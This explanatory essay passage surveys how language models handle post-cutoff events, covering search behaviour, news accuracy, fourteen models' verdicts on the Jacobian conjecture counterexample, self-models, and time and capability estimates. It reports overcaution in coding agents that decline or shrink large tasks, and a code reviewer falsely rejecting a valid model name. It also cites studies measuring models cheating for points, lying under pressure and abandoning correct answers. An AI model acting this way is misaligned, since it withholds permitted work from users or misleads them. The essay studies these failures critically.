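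In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) tested how well commercial models decide when to search. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions on common knowledge and 200 on details from news published on 17 and 18 November 2025, which to their knowledge was after the models' cutoffs. Each question included the option "not enough information". GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions and only 1% of the common-knowledge questions, so a chatbot can search selectively and still miss few questions that need a search.

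Mistral Small searched on only 39 of the news questions (20%) and got 38 of them right, so its search tool worked well when used. On the other 152, it chose "not enough information" 90 times, which suggests that it often detected that it lacked information but still didn't search. ChatGPT's answers about Venezuela were worse because they gave the user no indication that any information was missing.

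The models also searched more often when a question contained a year or a word such as "recent". GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 98% to 99% of these questions, but for only 82% and 77% of questions without such a cue. Mistral Small's rate was 34% with a cue and 2% without one. Earp's question about Machado had no such cue. Pathirage and Srijomkwan added this comparison after the experiment, so the two groups of questions may differ in other ways.

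Their news questions were probably easier to recognise as needing a search than the questions about Venezuela. One was which precious metal had fallen by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. A model has no stored answer to that, but it has a complete and confident answer about Maduro that is out of date.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, another model in the test, gave some answers that resemble Gemini's. On 79 news questions, it apparently searched and then chose "not enough information", and 31 of its explanations mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date. The researchers suspect that their own software failed to pass the search results on to the final answer. If so, the model saw only the question and treated it as fiction because of the date alone.

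### The cost of searching every time

Searching the web before every answer would be the obvious remedy, but CJR notes that live search uses a lot of computing power and adds delay. Chatbots differ widely in how often they search. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) sent the same 1,000 real user prompts to four models. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web on 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825.

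Developers can use instructions to influence whether a model searches, and Anthropic tells Claude to search first in some cases. To measure the effect of such instructions, Amani and colleagues swapped them between two OpenAI models, using versions that other people had extracted from the products and published. The model o4-mini searched for 478 prompts instead of 634 when given GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, and GPT-5.3-chat searched for 169 instead of 140 when given o4-mini's. Most of the difference between the two models remained after the swap.

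Search did not always improve answers. On the prompts for which GPT-5.3-chat chose to search, its factual accuracy averaged 3.50 out of 5 with search and 2.81 when the researchers turned search off. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly lower with search, at 3.29 against 3.41. Claude may have searched for many facts that were already in its training data. The grading may also have lowered its score with search. Amani and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from 2024, for automated grading of Claude's answers, and it could mark down correct facts because they came after its own cutoff.

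Search can also make a model too willing to answer. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) compared answerable questions with ones that have no good answer, including questions built on a false premise. Searching improved accuracy on the answerable questions but made models less likely to decline the others. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, found a similar change in ten chatbots between August 2024 and August 2025, as they gained web search. It commented that "eschewing caution has had a real cost" (Axios, *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation*, 2025). According to The Decoder, the share of news questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, while the share of answers repeating a false claim rose from 18% to 35%.

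These drawbacks are a good reason not to search for everything, but they are a much weaker excuse for the failure on Maduro. A question about a reported invasion is an obvious candidate for a search, and GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast show that a product can identify most such questions.

### Error rates on recent news

A month after the raid, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues tested six chatbots on same-day news (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). From 9 to 22 February, they asked the chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on BBC stories in six languages, with web search on. Gemini 3 Flash answered 95.6% correctly, GPT-5 85.0% and the older GPT-4o mini 69.0%. On the questions about the US and Canada, turning search off lowered the models' accuracy by 31 to 46 percentage points.

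The study does not count denials, but its nearest category is "inference override", in which a model finds evidence but follows its own reasoning or earlier beliefs instead. This accounts for 123 of the 1,497 errors, or about 1% of all answers. Gemini 3 Pro was the most prone to it, at 21% of its errors, which fits its trouble with dates. Failing to find a suitable source, or finding one with different details, caused more than 70% of all errors. But the test gave models little opportunity to deny an event, because each question stated the current date and offered five possible answers, and so presupposed that the event had happened.

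Suzgun and colleagues also altered some questions to make their premises false. One question attributed a figure about the White House's progress on a policy plan to the Heritage Foundation, when the BBC had credited a different organisation. GPT-5 accepted the false premise in 64% of such questions and Gemini 3 Pro in 20%. A model should dispute these premises, so training it simply to accept surprising claims would fix the Maduro error but make it more likely to accept false premises.

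In July 2026, Search Engine World, a trade site for search marketers, asked 15 assistants in their default settings about 44 facts that had recently changed, such as prices, laws and office-holders, and six that had not. It asked each question once in German and once in English. *AI Invented Zero Changes and Missed 242 Real Ones* reports that 242 answers about the changed facts, or about 18%, were outdated or wrong. No assistant invented a change to the other six facts. Claude made no errors in 100 answers, ChatGPT made 8, Perplexity 21 and Microsoft's Copilot 52.

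The site treats its counts as a rough guide. It credits the best results to systems that searched on every question, but Copilot also visibly searched and did worst. These errors are related to denial but milder, because the assistants gave old information without having been told the news. The errors suggest that chatbots go wrong mostly by missing changes, but six unchanged facts are too few to show that they never report changes that didn't happen.

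### Sudden events and steady trends

A model could not have predicted the raid. Pęzik and colleagues wanted unpredictable events like this to test training cutoffs, so they excluded scheduled ones. Months of US pressure on Maduro's government had given some warning, but that pressure came after September 2024, when the model's training data ended.

A model can still predict that surprises of this kind will happen somewhere. Suppose each of about 190 national leaders independently has a 5% chance per year of unexpectedly losing office. The chance that none does so in fifteen months is about five in a million. A model should therefore be almost certain that its list of world leaders is out of date, even though it has good reason to trust each entry. Users also ask about the leaders who are in the news, so the entries they mention are much more likely than average to be wrong.

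The Nobel Peace Prize is easier to anticipate, because the committee normally announces a winner every October. If ChatGPT's training data ended before October 2025, which would explain the denial, it should have inferred by January that someone had won the 2025 prize. It couldn't have inferred who, but it had no grounds for ruling out Machado.

A model can predict even more about AI, because new systems come out regularly and improve on earlier ones. A model trained on the history of AI up to January 2026 should predict that several new Gemini models will appear by the autumn and do things that earlier ones could not. A report of an unfamiliar model with a higher version number would fit that prediction. To make it, though, the model has to accept today's date and project the trend forward from its cutoff, instead of treating the latest systems in its training data as the newest ones.

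A trend is much less useful for predicting any single achievement. A model can expect AI to solve harder mathematical problems than before without knowing which ones or when. A report that AI has settled a particular famous question is therefore partly like the report of the raid, and the model would need to search or check the mathematics to find out whether it is true.

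## Fourteen models judge a real counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

On 19 July 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on X that the Jacobian conjecture, a problem open since 1939, was false. Monash Lens took the title of *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* from the opening words of his post. Alpöge works at Anthropic and had found a counterexample with the company's model Claude Fable 5. The post gave one formula and three points, so a model with no record of the result can test it with algebra and some calculus, without having to trust the person who reports it.

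### The conjecture and the map

A polynomial map in three variables takes a point (x, y, z) and returns three new numbers, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or squeezes space near each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, no two nearby inputs share an output, so the map is reversible close to that point. The conjecture is that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map must reverse the whole map.

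*A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the mathematician Terence Tao's blog What's new, puts this more simply. The conjecture says that a polynomial map that is reversible near every point is reversible overall. This isn't true of all functions. For example, the exponential function on the complex numbers has a non-zero derivative everywhere, yet it equals 1 at both 0 and 2πi. A counterexample to the conjecture has to be a polynomial map that behaves the same way.

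Alpöge's map turns (x, y, z) into these three numbers:

f₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

f₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

f₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

Tao's post derives the seemingly arbitrary formula from ordinary multiplication. A cubic that is the product of three different linear factors can be split into a linear part and a quadratic part in three ways, so multiplying the parts sends three inputs to the same output. Multiplication is still locally reversible as long as the root of the linear part stays apart from the roots of the quadratic part, because a small change then cannot swap them. With suitable restrictions, the inputs and outputs both become ordinary three-dimensional space, and the result is Alpöge's map with the variables slightly changed.

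The conjecture also fails in every higher dimension, because one can add variables that the map leaves unchanged. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) builds many more examples from a related geometric idea. The two-dimensional case is still open.

### Checking the counterexample by hand

To refute the conjecture, the map must send different points to the same place, and its Jacobian determinant must be the same non-zero number everywhere. The first condition takes only a few lines to check. At (0, 0, −1/4), every term containing x or y vanishes, which leaves f₁ = −1/4, f₂ = 0 and f₃ = 0.

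At (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. Then:

f₁ = (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

f₂ = −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

f₃ = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), differs from the second only in the signs of x and y. Reversing both signs leaves f₁ unchanged and reverses the signs of f₂ and f₃, which are both zero at the second point. All three points therefore map to (−1/4, 0, 0), so no inverse can exist, because it would have to send that point back to all three.

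The determinant comes from a grid of nine derivatives, with one row for each of f₁, f₂ and f₃ and one column for each of x, y and z. At the origin, only the linear terms contribute, which are z in f₁, y in f₂ and 2x in f₃. The rows are (0, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 0), so the determinant is 1 × (0 × 0 − 1 × 2) = −2.

A checker must still show that the determinant is −2 everywhere, and a careless one could easily skip this. This step matters because adding x⁴ − x² to f₃ gives a map that passes every test so far but is not a counterexample. The added term is zero when x is 0, 1 or −1, so the three points still map to the same point. Its derivative is zero at x = 0, so the determinant at the origin is still −2. But at (1, 0, 0) the determinant of the altered map is −4.

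A full check means multiplying out the determinant and confirming that every term except the constant cancels. For a general map of degree seven in three variables, 1,329 coefficients must be zero. (Tao's post gives 1,299, which is an arithmetic slip.) Tao concludes that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find such a map, although checking it is extremely quick.

Computer algebra software does the multiplication exactly, and Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* gives Mathematica code for it. Within two days of the announcement, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) had checked the counterexample in Isabelle, a proof assistant that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. Their *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* proves that its nine formulas are the derivatives of the map, that the determinant is −2 at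 every point, and that the map has no polynomial inverse.

A model without software could check that the determinant is −2 everywhere by multiplying everything out in its reasoning trace or by trying random points. The determinant of this map has degree at most 14. If it were not constant, then by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma it would equal −2 at no more than 1.4% of the points whose coordinates are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000. Getting −2 at three of these points, chosen at random, would leave almost no doubt that the determinant is constant.

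### Fourteen answers without a search tool

A few days after the announcement, Max Woolf, who blogs as minimaxir (2026), gave the map to fourteen models from different developers. None had a web search tool, so they could not look up the result. He used each model's default settings and reports one answer per model. The prompt began "Help, I think I found a counter example to the Jacobian conjecture" and then gave the formula, the determinant and the three points. It presents the user as an amateur claiming the discovery as their own.

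Seven models confirmed the counterexample: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.5, Qwen3.7 Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite. Gemini's reply was the most enthusiastic. It called the map a possible "genuine, historic counterexample" and urged the user to write it up and post it online at once.

Another five models rejected the counterexample: GLM 5.2, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Inception's Mercury 2, Cohere's North Mini Code and Poolside's Laguna XS 2.1. All five wrongly argued that the determinant is not constant. Woolf writes that he lacks the mathematics to find the flaw in their arguments.

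MiniMax M3 gave no answer because it reached its length limit while still working. Claude Opus 4.8 assumed the counterexample already existed and asked for more information before confirming or denying it. Woolf calls this lazy, and the model could have done the calculation. But its assumption was correct, so in that respect it understood the situation better than Gemini did.

Some of the confirmations came with an odd reservation. Qwen wrote that the map was a counterexample if it was "exactly as intended by its original author" and not the result of a typo. The author's intention makes no difference, because a formula that passes the check refutes the conjecture even if someone typed it by accident.

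### A cat at the keyboard

Woolf had expected more disbelief. He found no scepticism in the reasoning traces about a random person making the discovery, so he tried a less likely discoverer. In the second prompt, he wrote that his cat had jumped on the keyboard and "this strange equation popped up??". He kept the formula, determinant and points the same.

He reports that the models reached similar conclusions, with more jokes. GPT-5.6 Sol asked for careful independent verification and proposed the cat as first author if the formula was correct. DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that false counterexamples had appeared before and that the conjecture was open as of its training cutoff, but said the map held up at the points it had checked. Nemotron again rejected the map and accused the cat of lying about the determinant. It also called the map cubic, although the map has degree seven.

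The answers Woolf quotes vary more than his summary suggests. Mercury 2, which had rejected the counterexample the first time, checked the two statements and called them "perfectly consistent". GLM 5.2 had also rejected it, and its new reasoning trace includes the questions of whether the determinant "really is -2 everywhere" and whether this might be a known counterexample. Woolf describes this as scepticism that the model eventually overcame. MiniMax M3, which had not managed to answer the first time, accepted that the map was reversible near every point and sent three points to one, but it never mentioned the conjecture.

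The cat may have had little to do with these changes. The second prompt also left out the name of the Jacobian conjecture, so a model could start the calculation without being told that the result would disprove a famous conjecture. Three models that had failed on the first prompt did better on the second. But answers vary from run to run, and two of the three might have changed theirs if Woolf had sent the first prompt again.

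### Faulty algebra and a prior that bends it

Having learned that the conjecture was open cannot alone explain the five rejections, because every model in the test had learned that, including the seven that confirmed the result. The simplest alternative to disbelief is that the five made mistakes. The calculation is long, and North Mini Code and Laguna XS 2.1 are small models, to judge by their names.

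Mistakes in this calculation also almost always make a real counterexample look false, and they rarely make a false one look real. When the determinant is expanded along its last column, the terms containing z² are x⁴(1 + xy)⁴z² multiplied by 18, −27 and 9, which sum to zero. One wrong sign leaves a remainder, so the determinant no longer looks constant. A model that is weak at algebra would therefore make this kind of error even with no bias about the conjecture.

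A low prior could make the same slips far more common in the final answers. Suppose a model makes a mistake in one calculation out of five. If it calculates once and reports the result, it will wrongly reject the map 20% of the time. Now suppose that whenever it gets −2, it recalculates because the conjecture is supposed to be open, up to four more times, and stops as soon as it finds a "problem". The chance that at least one of the five calculations is wrong is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. The model does each calculation honestly, but it checks results it doesn't expect more strictly than results it does.

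A prior that a term will be left over could also make a model more likely to write one down during the calculation. Or the prior could lead the model to reject the conclusion even after doing the algebra correctly. Woolf's description doesn't fit this last possibility well, because all five rejections rested on a claim about the determinant.

Woolf published the responses from both prompts, so anyone with computer algebra could find the first false line in each rejection. A rejection also implies that the determinant differs from −2 at some point, which is easy to refute. The most informative trace would be one in which the model gets −2, remarks that the conjecture is open, and then recalculates until the answer changes. An early error before any mention of the conjecture's status would suggest that the model is simply weak at algebra.

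However, the transcripts cannot prove either explanation. A model's expectations might cause it to write a wrong sign even if its trace never mentions them, and some developers release only summaries of traces. The transcripts also cannot show what a model would have done with the same formula if nobody had called it a counterexample.

Even the count of seven to five could easily change if the test were repeated, because a model that succeeds only one time in twenty can happen to succeed once, and a model that usually succeeds can happen to fail. The test shows that models can accept this result without searching and that some fail to, but it is a poor basis for ranking them.

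### An experiment to separate the explanations

Woolf did not include a false counterexample. The altered map above, with x⁴ − x² added to f₃, would be a good one, because a model has to examine the determinant away from the origin to catch the error. If a model confirmed this map too, its confirmation of the real one would be weak evidence that it had checked the algebra, since it may have just agreed with the user. This control would test the seven confirmations but do little to explain the five rejections, because weak algebra and a strong prior would both lead a model to reject the false counterexample.

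Explaining the rejections requires a neutral version of the real problem. It would give the model Alpöge's three polynomials and ask for the determinant, without mentioning the conjecture, the expected value or the three points. A constant determinant is unremarkable by itself, since every polynomial map with a polynomial inverse has one. If a model fails as often on this version as on Woolf's prompt, the errors come from its algebra. If it finds −2 on the neutral version but a variable determinant when someone announces a counterexample, the announcement has affected the calculation.

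Each model would need many runs of each version. With thirty runs per version, a drop from 80% correct to 40% would usually be easy to distinguish from chance. Two more versions would also help, one that names the conjecture but doesn't say who found the map, and another that says an amateur found it. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, Cook (2026) quotes Claude as saying that mathematicians had been divided over whether the conjecture was true. A model could therefore find a counterexample fairly plausible and still doubt that a stranger in a chat had discovered one.

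The experiment is still possible with recent models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, whose training data ends before Alpöge's post. Later models may recognise the formula, so a tester would have to disguise it. Tao's version in other variables, whose determinant is −1, would be harder to recognise, and Gao's further examples would provide new test cases.

### Claude meets its own discovery

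Claude Fable 5 found the map after its own training cutoff, so it too has no stored knowledge of the result. No model can learn in training what people will later use it to do. Woolf quotes a commenter on the forum Hacker News who gave the counterexample to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and watched it verify the result in seven ways. Another user published a conversation in which Claude Fable 5 behaved similarly, then searched the web and learned that Claude had found the counterexample.

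Some rechecking makes sense, though seven checks may look excessive. Suppose the odds are a million to one against a chat user having a real counterexample to a famous conjecture, and a false one would pass any single check one time in ten. If the checks are independent, six passes bring the odds to even and a seventh makes them ten to one in favour. With exact computer algebra, a false pass should be far rarer than one in ten, so two different programs would be enough. Repeating the same method adds little, because the same mistake could recur each time.

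A model shown this counterexample is in a much better position than Gemini 3 was when Andrej Karpathy showed it news articles, because nobody can forge the value of a determinant. The evidence holds even if the model thinks the user is lying or the conversation is a test. *One Tiny Map* (Aragon, 2026) describes an AI system that at first refused to believe the news, citing the long record of failed claims about famous problems. It then calculated the determinant, substituted the three points and withdrew its objection. This is only an anecdote, since the essay doesn't name the system and also promotes Aragon's own verification tool, but doubting the claim, checking it and then accepting it is the right sequence.

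Models can respond quite differently when they aren't given the formula. Two days after Alpöge's post, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before a counterexample was found. Claude replied that the premise was wrong and that "no counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture has been found". It then asked for a source and offered to look into the claim, which would have been a sensible first response. To check the claim by mathematics alone, Claude would have had to rediscover the counterexample, so it should have either searched or said that it couldn't tell.

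A model can check a claim in a conversation when the context contains something whose relevant properties it can work out for itself. The sentence "AI has disproved the Jacobian conjecture" contains nothing of that kind, but given three polynomials and three points, the model can check most of the claim by calculation. A very long proof is usually not checkable in this way, because the model cannot work through it in one reply.

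The calculation can confirm the mathematics, but not who found the map, when, or whether an AI system was involved. Gemini 3.5 Flash verified the formula correctly and then advised the user to publish it, although Alpöge already had. Without a search tool, the model could not check whether someone had announced the result after its cutoff, but it could have noted the possibility.

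## What models believe about themselves and about newer models

Algebra can confirm Alpöge's counterexample, but whether a model finds it plausible that an AI system discovered the map depends on what the model has learned about AI. This consists of a peer-model and a self-model. The peer-model covers other AI systems, including which ones exist and what they can do, while the self-model covers the model's own identity, abilities and limits. Both are already out of date when the model is first used.

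### A self-model assembled from older text

Training data mostly covers older AI systems, and nobody can describe how a new model behaves before it exists. A model therefore learns what AI assistants are like from accounts of its predecessors.

A model's picture of AI can be far out of date. The evaluation group METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, counted in human working time. Monperrus reports in *Coding agents sense of time* that METR found this length doubles roughly every seven months. Suppose the average page about AI in a model's training data is two years old when someone uses the model. Two years is about 3.4 doublings, so the page describes systems that could handle tasks only about a tenth as long as today's systems can.

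The developer can correct a model's beliefs about itself and newer models in later training or in the system prompt. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives an idea of how much needs correcting. In the product section, dated 1 September, Anthropic tells the model its name, that it is the newest member of the Claude 5 family, and that its tier sits above Claude Opus. Anthropic then lists the most recent sibling models, Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with the exact strings programmers use to request them, such as "claude-opus-5". It also warns that users can switch models mid-conversation, so earlier messages that claim a different name or knowledge cutoff may be accurate. Without this warning, the model might think a sibling's true statement was a mistake.

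A system prompt also goes out of date, but a developer can rewrite it in minutes. The September text describes Fable 5.1 as the newest model, but Anthropic's *Models overview* now lists its successor, Claude Fable 5.2. The product section doesn't mention other companies' models, so for those Claude has to rely on stored knowledge, search, or Anthropic's separate rules about claims it cannot verify.

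This prompt applies only in Anthropic's own apps, and a company that builds on the model has to write its own. This can lead to confusion, as in a thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor titled *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking is being sometimes redirected to older models*. A user had selected Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model said its knowledge ended in 2024 and it did not know of the newer models. The user suspected Cursor of secretly using an older model, reasoning that the real Sonnet 4.5 would surely know about the 4.5 family. Cursor replied that it never swaps models, that Claude 4's training data included information about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and that models without a system prompt have no self-knowledge. The last claim is too strong, since a developer can teach a model its name in training. The user's reasoning was also flawed, because a genuine new model could easily know nothing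 about its own family.

### An account that fits any assistant

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether a model's account of itself is really about that model. They used nine evaluations of behaviours such as demographic bias, cheating for points and lying under pressure. They tested nine models from six labs and ran three of the models both with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve versions.

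In one evaluation, a model answers exam questions in many subjects, such as law, and after each answer a simulated user insists that a different one is correct. The researchers record how often the model abandons a correct answer in each subject, and separately ask it to predict these rates. The score is the correlation between the predicted and measured rates, where 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly with the behaviour and 0 means they are unrelated.

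When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions about themselves scored +0.04 on average. Seeing the exact test questions raised the average to +0.24. The researchers then showed the models the same questions but asked what "capable AI agents in general" would do, and the score was +0.28. The difference between the last two scores is small enough to be chance, so the models' predictions about themselves matched their behaviour no better than their predictions about AI agents in general did.

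Blandfort and Pawar also compared each model's answers about itself with the measured behaviour of every model. The answers matched the model's own behaviour at +0.27 and other models' behaviour at +0.25, a self-advantage of only +0.02. Models also showed no special insight when given their own past results. Their predictions from that record scored +0.19, while Claude Sonnet 4, reading the same record as an outside analyst, scored +0.28. Larger models did not describe themselves detectably better than smaller ones, although the data cannot rule out a small improvement.

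Blandfort and Pawar think the models share a general picture of AI assistants, learned from text about such assistants, and that nothing in ordinary training rewards a model for tracking its own tendencies. If they are right, the picture should also be outdated, but their experiments do not test this. One could test it by checking whether a new model's answers about itself fit its predecessors better than the model itself.

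The study measures behavioural tendencies, so it supports the idea of a generic self-model but does not directly show that models underestimate their abilities. One of its nine evaluations did measure ability, as accuracy on exam questions by subject. The models mostly found the same subjects hard, and only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to a model, so self-knowledge could add little to their predictions. Models also made more favourable predictions for themselves than for AI agents in general. They predicted higher accuracy for themselves on the exam questions and lower rates of harmful behaviour, with the rates about 15 percentage points lower when they had only a description.

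Training can improve a model's self-model. Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour, which made them better at predicting the recorded behaviours. But the fine-tuning also changed how the models behaved, so their self-descriptions were partly of their earlier behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) reports gains from reinforcement learning in three open models. It likewise attributes these gains to better prediction of behaviour, not to privileged access to the causes of a model's outputs.

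Giving a model facts about itself in the context seems more dependable than expecting it to work them out. Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *LADDER* that models can accurately report performance information they are given, but struggle to judge their abilities reliably from experience in a conversation. Developers therefore have good reason to state a model's name, related models and abilities in the system prompt.

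### Coding assistants that reject new model names

Programmers often run into a model's outdated beliefs about other models when they write software that calls an AI model, because the code has to contain the exact name of the model it calls. In June 2025, a programmer changed a program to use Claude Sonnet 4 instead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. BugBot, Cursor's automated code reviewer, flagged the change as a bug. Its warning, which the programmer reported in *FALSE BUG*, was that the new name was invalid, that "Claude 4" did not exist, and that calls to the model would fail. All of this was wrong, since Anthropic had released the model the month before.

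BugBot rejected the name for breaking Anthropic's naming conventions. The name did break the old convention, because Anthropic had moved the number from the middle ("claude-3-5-sonnet") to the end ("claude-sonnet-4"). The names have kept changing, and a model that has only seen Haiku, Sonnet and Opus has even more reason to doubt "claude-fable-5-1". A single request to Anthropic's service would have shown that the name worked, and if BugBot couldn't send one, it could have asked the programmer to try it.

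The change is harder to notice when a model replaces the name without comment. In *Why is Replit by default implementing depreciated LLM versions*, a user of Replit, a service whose AI agent builds apps, complains of having to look up the latest model names for the agent, which still tried to connect to GPT-3.5. Another participant suggests having the agent read OpenAI's current list of models, or adding an instruction to use "gpt-4o" and not modify the name. The first suggestion will last longer, because a fixed name eventually becomes outdated.

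Models make the same mistake with ordinary software tools. Microsoft (2026) describes a coding agent that kept using an old program, Yeoman, after the company had released a replacement. When the developers told the agent to use the new tool, it treated the instruction as imprecise and went back to Yeoman. Microsoft blames the many tutorials that recommend Yeoman. It adds that a model is less likely to confuse a new tool with its predecessor if the tool has a distinctive name rather than one like "the new SDK".

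Many AI models are named with a familiar family name and a higher number. An assistant that has never encountered "Claude 4" can easily assume the name is a mistake and substitute the version it knows. Gemini 3 called GPT-5.2 speculative even though the search results in its context mentioned the model. An assistant should leave an unfamiliar model name alone unless it has evidence, such as an error message, that the name doesn't work. New model names appear every few weeks, and a wrong one usually fails at the first attempt, so trusting the programmer does little harm.

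### Human weeks for minutes of work

Coding agents also overestimate how long their own work will take. Monperrus reports that Claude Code, when asked to plan a feature, estimated three to four weeks and then finished in eleven minutes. He also cites a user whose agent estimated six to eight hours for work that took about ten minutes, which was roughly 40 times too long. Users of Replit's agent tell similar stories in *Implementation timeline accuracy*. When one user pointed out that the agent was an AI developer, it replied, "I was estimating for a human developer." It then gave a new estimate in minutes and finished in half that time.

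Monperrus gives two reasons why models overestimate how long their programming work will take. Almost everything a model has read about the duration of programming work describes people, and the model has no clock to show that it works faster. A person who finishes a supposed week's work in ten minutes will revise the next estimate, but a model keeps making the same error because it doesn't perceive the ten minutes passing unless something in the context records them.

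The estimates may be quite accurate for people. In METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a language model estimated how long tasks would take a human, and on average its answers were within a factor of two to three of people's own estimates. The comparison covered only 34 samples, but it suggests that "three weeks" is often a reasonable estimate for a person, and that the model doesn't account for the fact that it will do the work itself.

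Errors are smaller in controlled experiments. For *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) asked four models how many seconds each of 68 tasks would take them, then timed the models on those tasks. GPT-5 typically overestimated by a factor of about six, and GPT-4o by a factor of nearly four. Two small open models typically underestimated, and their guesses had no clear relation to the real times. Garikaparthi also chose eleven pairs of tasks in which the task labelled harder took less time. GPT-5 identified the slower task in only two, which suggests it was judging by apparent difficulty.

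*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer models on 222 longer tasks, including programming, computer use and research. The models' forecasts of their own running time were too high in 83% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 66% for GPT-6 Astra and 63% for Claude Fable 5.1. All three had a median forecast of 15 minutes, while their median running times were 6, 10 and 13 minutes. On average, Sol overestimated by a factor of three and the other two by a factor of less than one and a half, so no model's forecasts were close to the weeks a human might need.

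*Your agents are not time aware*, a post about an earlier stage of the same project, reports that Sol overestimated the time by a factor of 9.9 on the tasks it completed successfully, so newer models may not have learned how fast they are. The model was the same, so the choice of tasks and the method must matter a great deal. Wording probably matters too, since the AgentTime prompt is about how long the task will take "you", whereas a user who requests a project plan doesn't say who will carry it out.

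The post also reports that Claude Fable 5 and Sol gave time estimates three to four times longer for a skilled human than for themselves, and that they expected to be slightly faster than "a frontier AI agent". For rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the programming language Lua, Fable 5 predicted 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 minutes, or about two years of full-time work, for a person. These models evidently represent themselves as faster than people, at least on large tasks, but they may fail to use that knowledge when a request looks like ordinary project planning.

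Anthropic has dealt with the problem by telling Claude Code never to suggest timelines such as "this will take 2-3 weeks", according to a copy of its instructions that a developer captured and published as *Claude Code System Prompt*. This hides the error but doesn't correct the model's belief about how fast it works. Monperrus suggests giving the model a conversion rate, such as one human week to about ten minutes of its own work. But any fixed rate will become wrong as models get faster, so he prefers to log how long each task took and put the latest entries in the context.

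### Abilities that models deny

There is much less evidence that models deny abilities they have. Monperrus argues that inflated time estimates lead coding agents to turn down large jobs. An agent may declare a thorough reorganisation of the code out of scope and make a small repair instead, or stop after four minutes to ask whether to begin a phase it expects to take two weeks. This is plausible, but he doesn't count how often it happens. An agent could also have other reasons to stop, such as a developer's instruction to ask before making big changes.

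An unofficial copy of Claude Code's instructions on the site CodeDocs Vault includes a passage that would counteract such refusals. It tells the model that it is "highly capable" and should let the user judge whether a task is too large. If the copy is accurate, Anthropic probably had some such concern, but the passage doesn't show whether the model had been refusing tasks it could do.

In the forum post *How can I know what model I'm actually using?*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity reports selecting a Claude model and asking about the 2024 US presidential election. The model replied that the result was past its cutoff, but in the same answer gave the correct electoral vote, 312 to 226. It was wrong about where its knowledge ended, which would fit the Lodz benchmark, in which more than half of the models stated a cutoff earlier than the measured one. This is only one conversation,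 though, and the user was not sure which model had answered.

### Overconfidence about success

Most studies find that models overestimate their own abilities, which is the opposite of what we would expect if outdated text simply made them underestimate themselves. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 Python programming tasks, and separately had them try. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Newer and more capable models were not generally better at predicting their own success, although the Claude models improved from one generation to the next.

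In a second experiment, the researchers offered each model nine paid contracts in a row. A success earned a dollar and a failure cost one, so a contract with a success probability of p is worth 2p − 1 dollars on average. The researchers chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them, so accepting every contract would earn nothing on average, while a perfect judge of its own ability would earn 50 cents per contract offered. A model that believes its chance is 80% expects 60 cents from a contract that is worth nothing on average. The models' choices were roughly rational given their estimates, but the estimates were too high. Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned from its failures and came to accept only about half of the contracts, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed.

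In the third experiment, models gave a new estimate after every step of longer software repairs. Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. Models trained in reasoning did no better than the others.

These models are about a year old or older, but later models have also been overconfident. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked newer open models to predict their success on tasks in a computer terminal. GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points, and the small Qwen3.5-9B by 38. The errors were slightly larger on a harder set of tasks. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which five models overestimated by 20% to 60% the chance that their answers to reasoning problems were correct.

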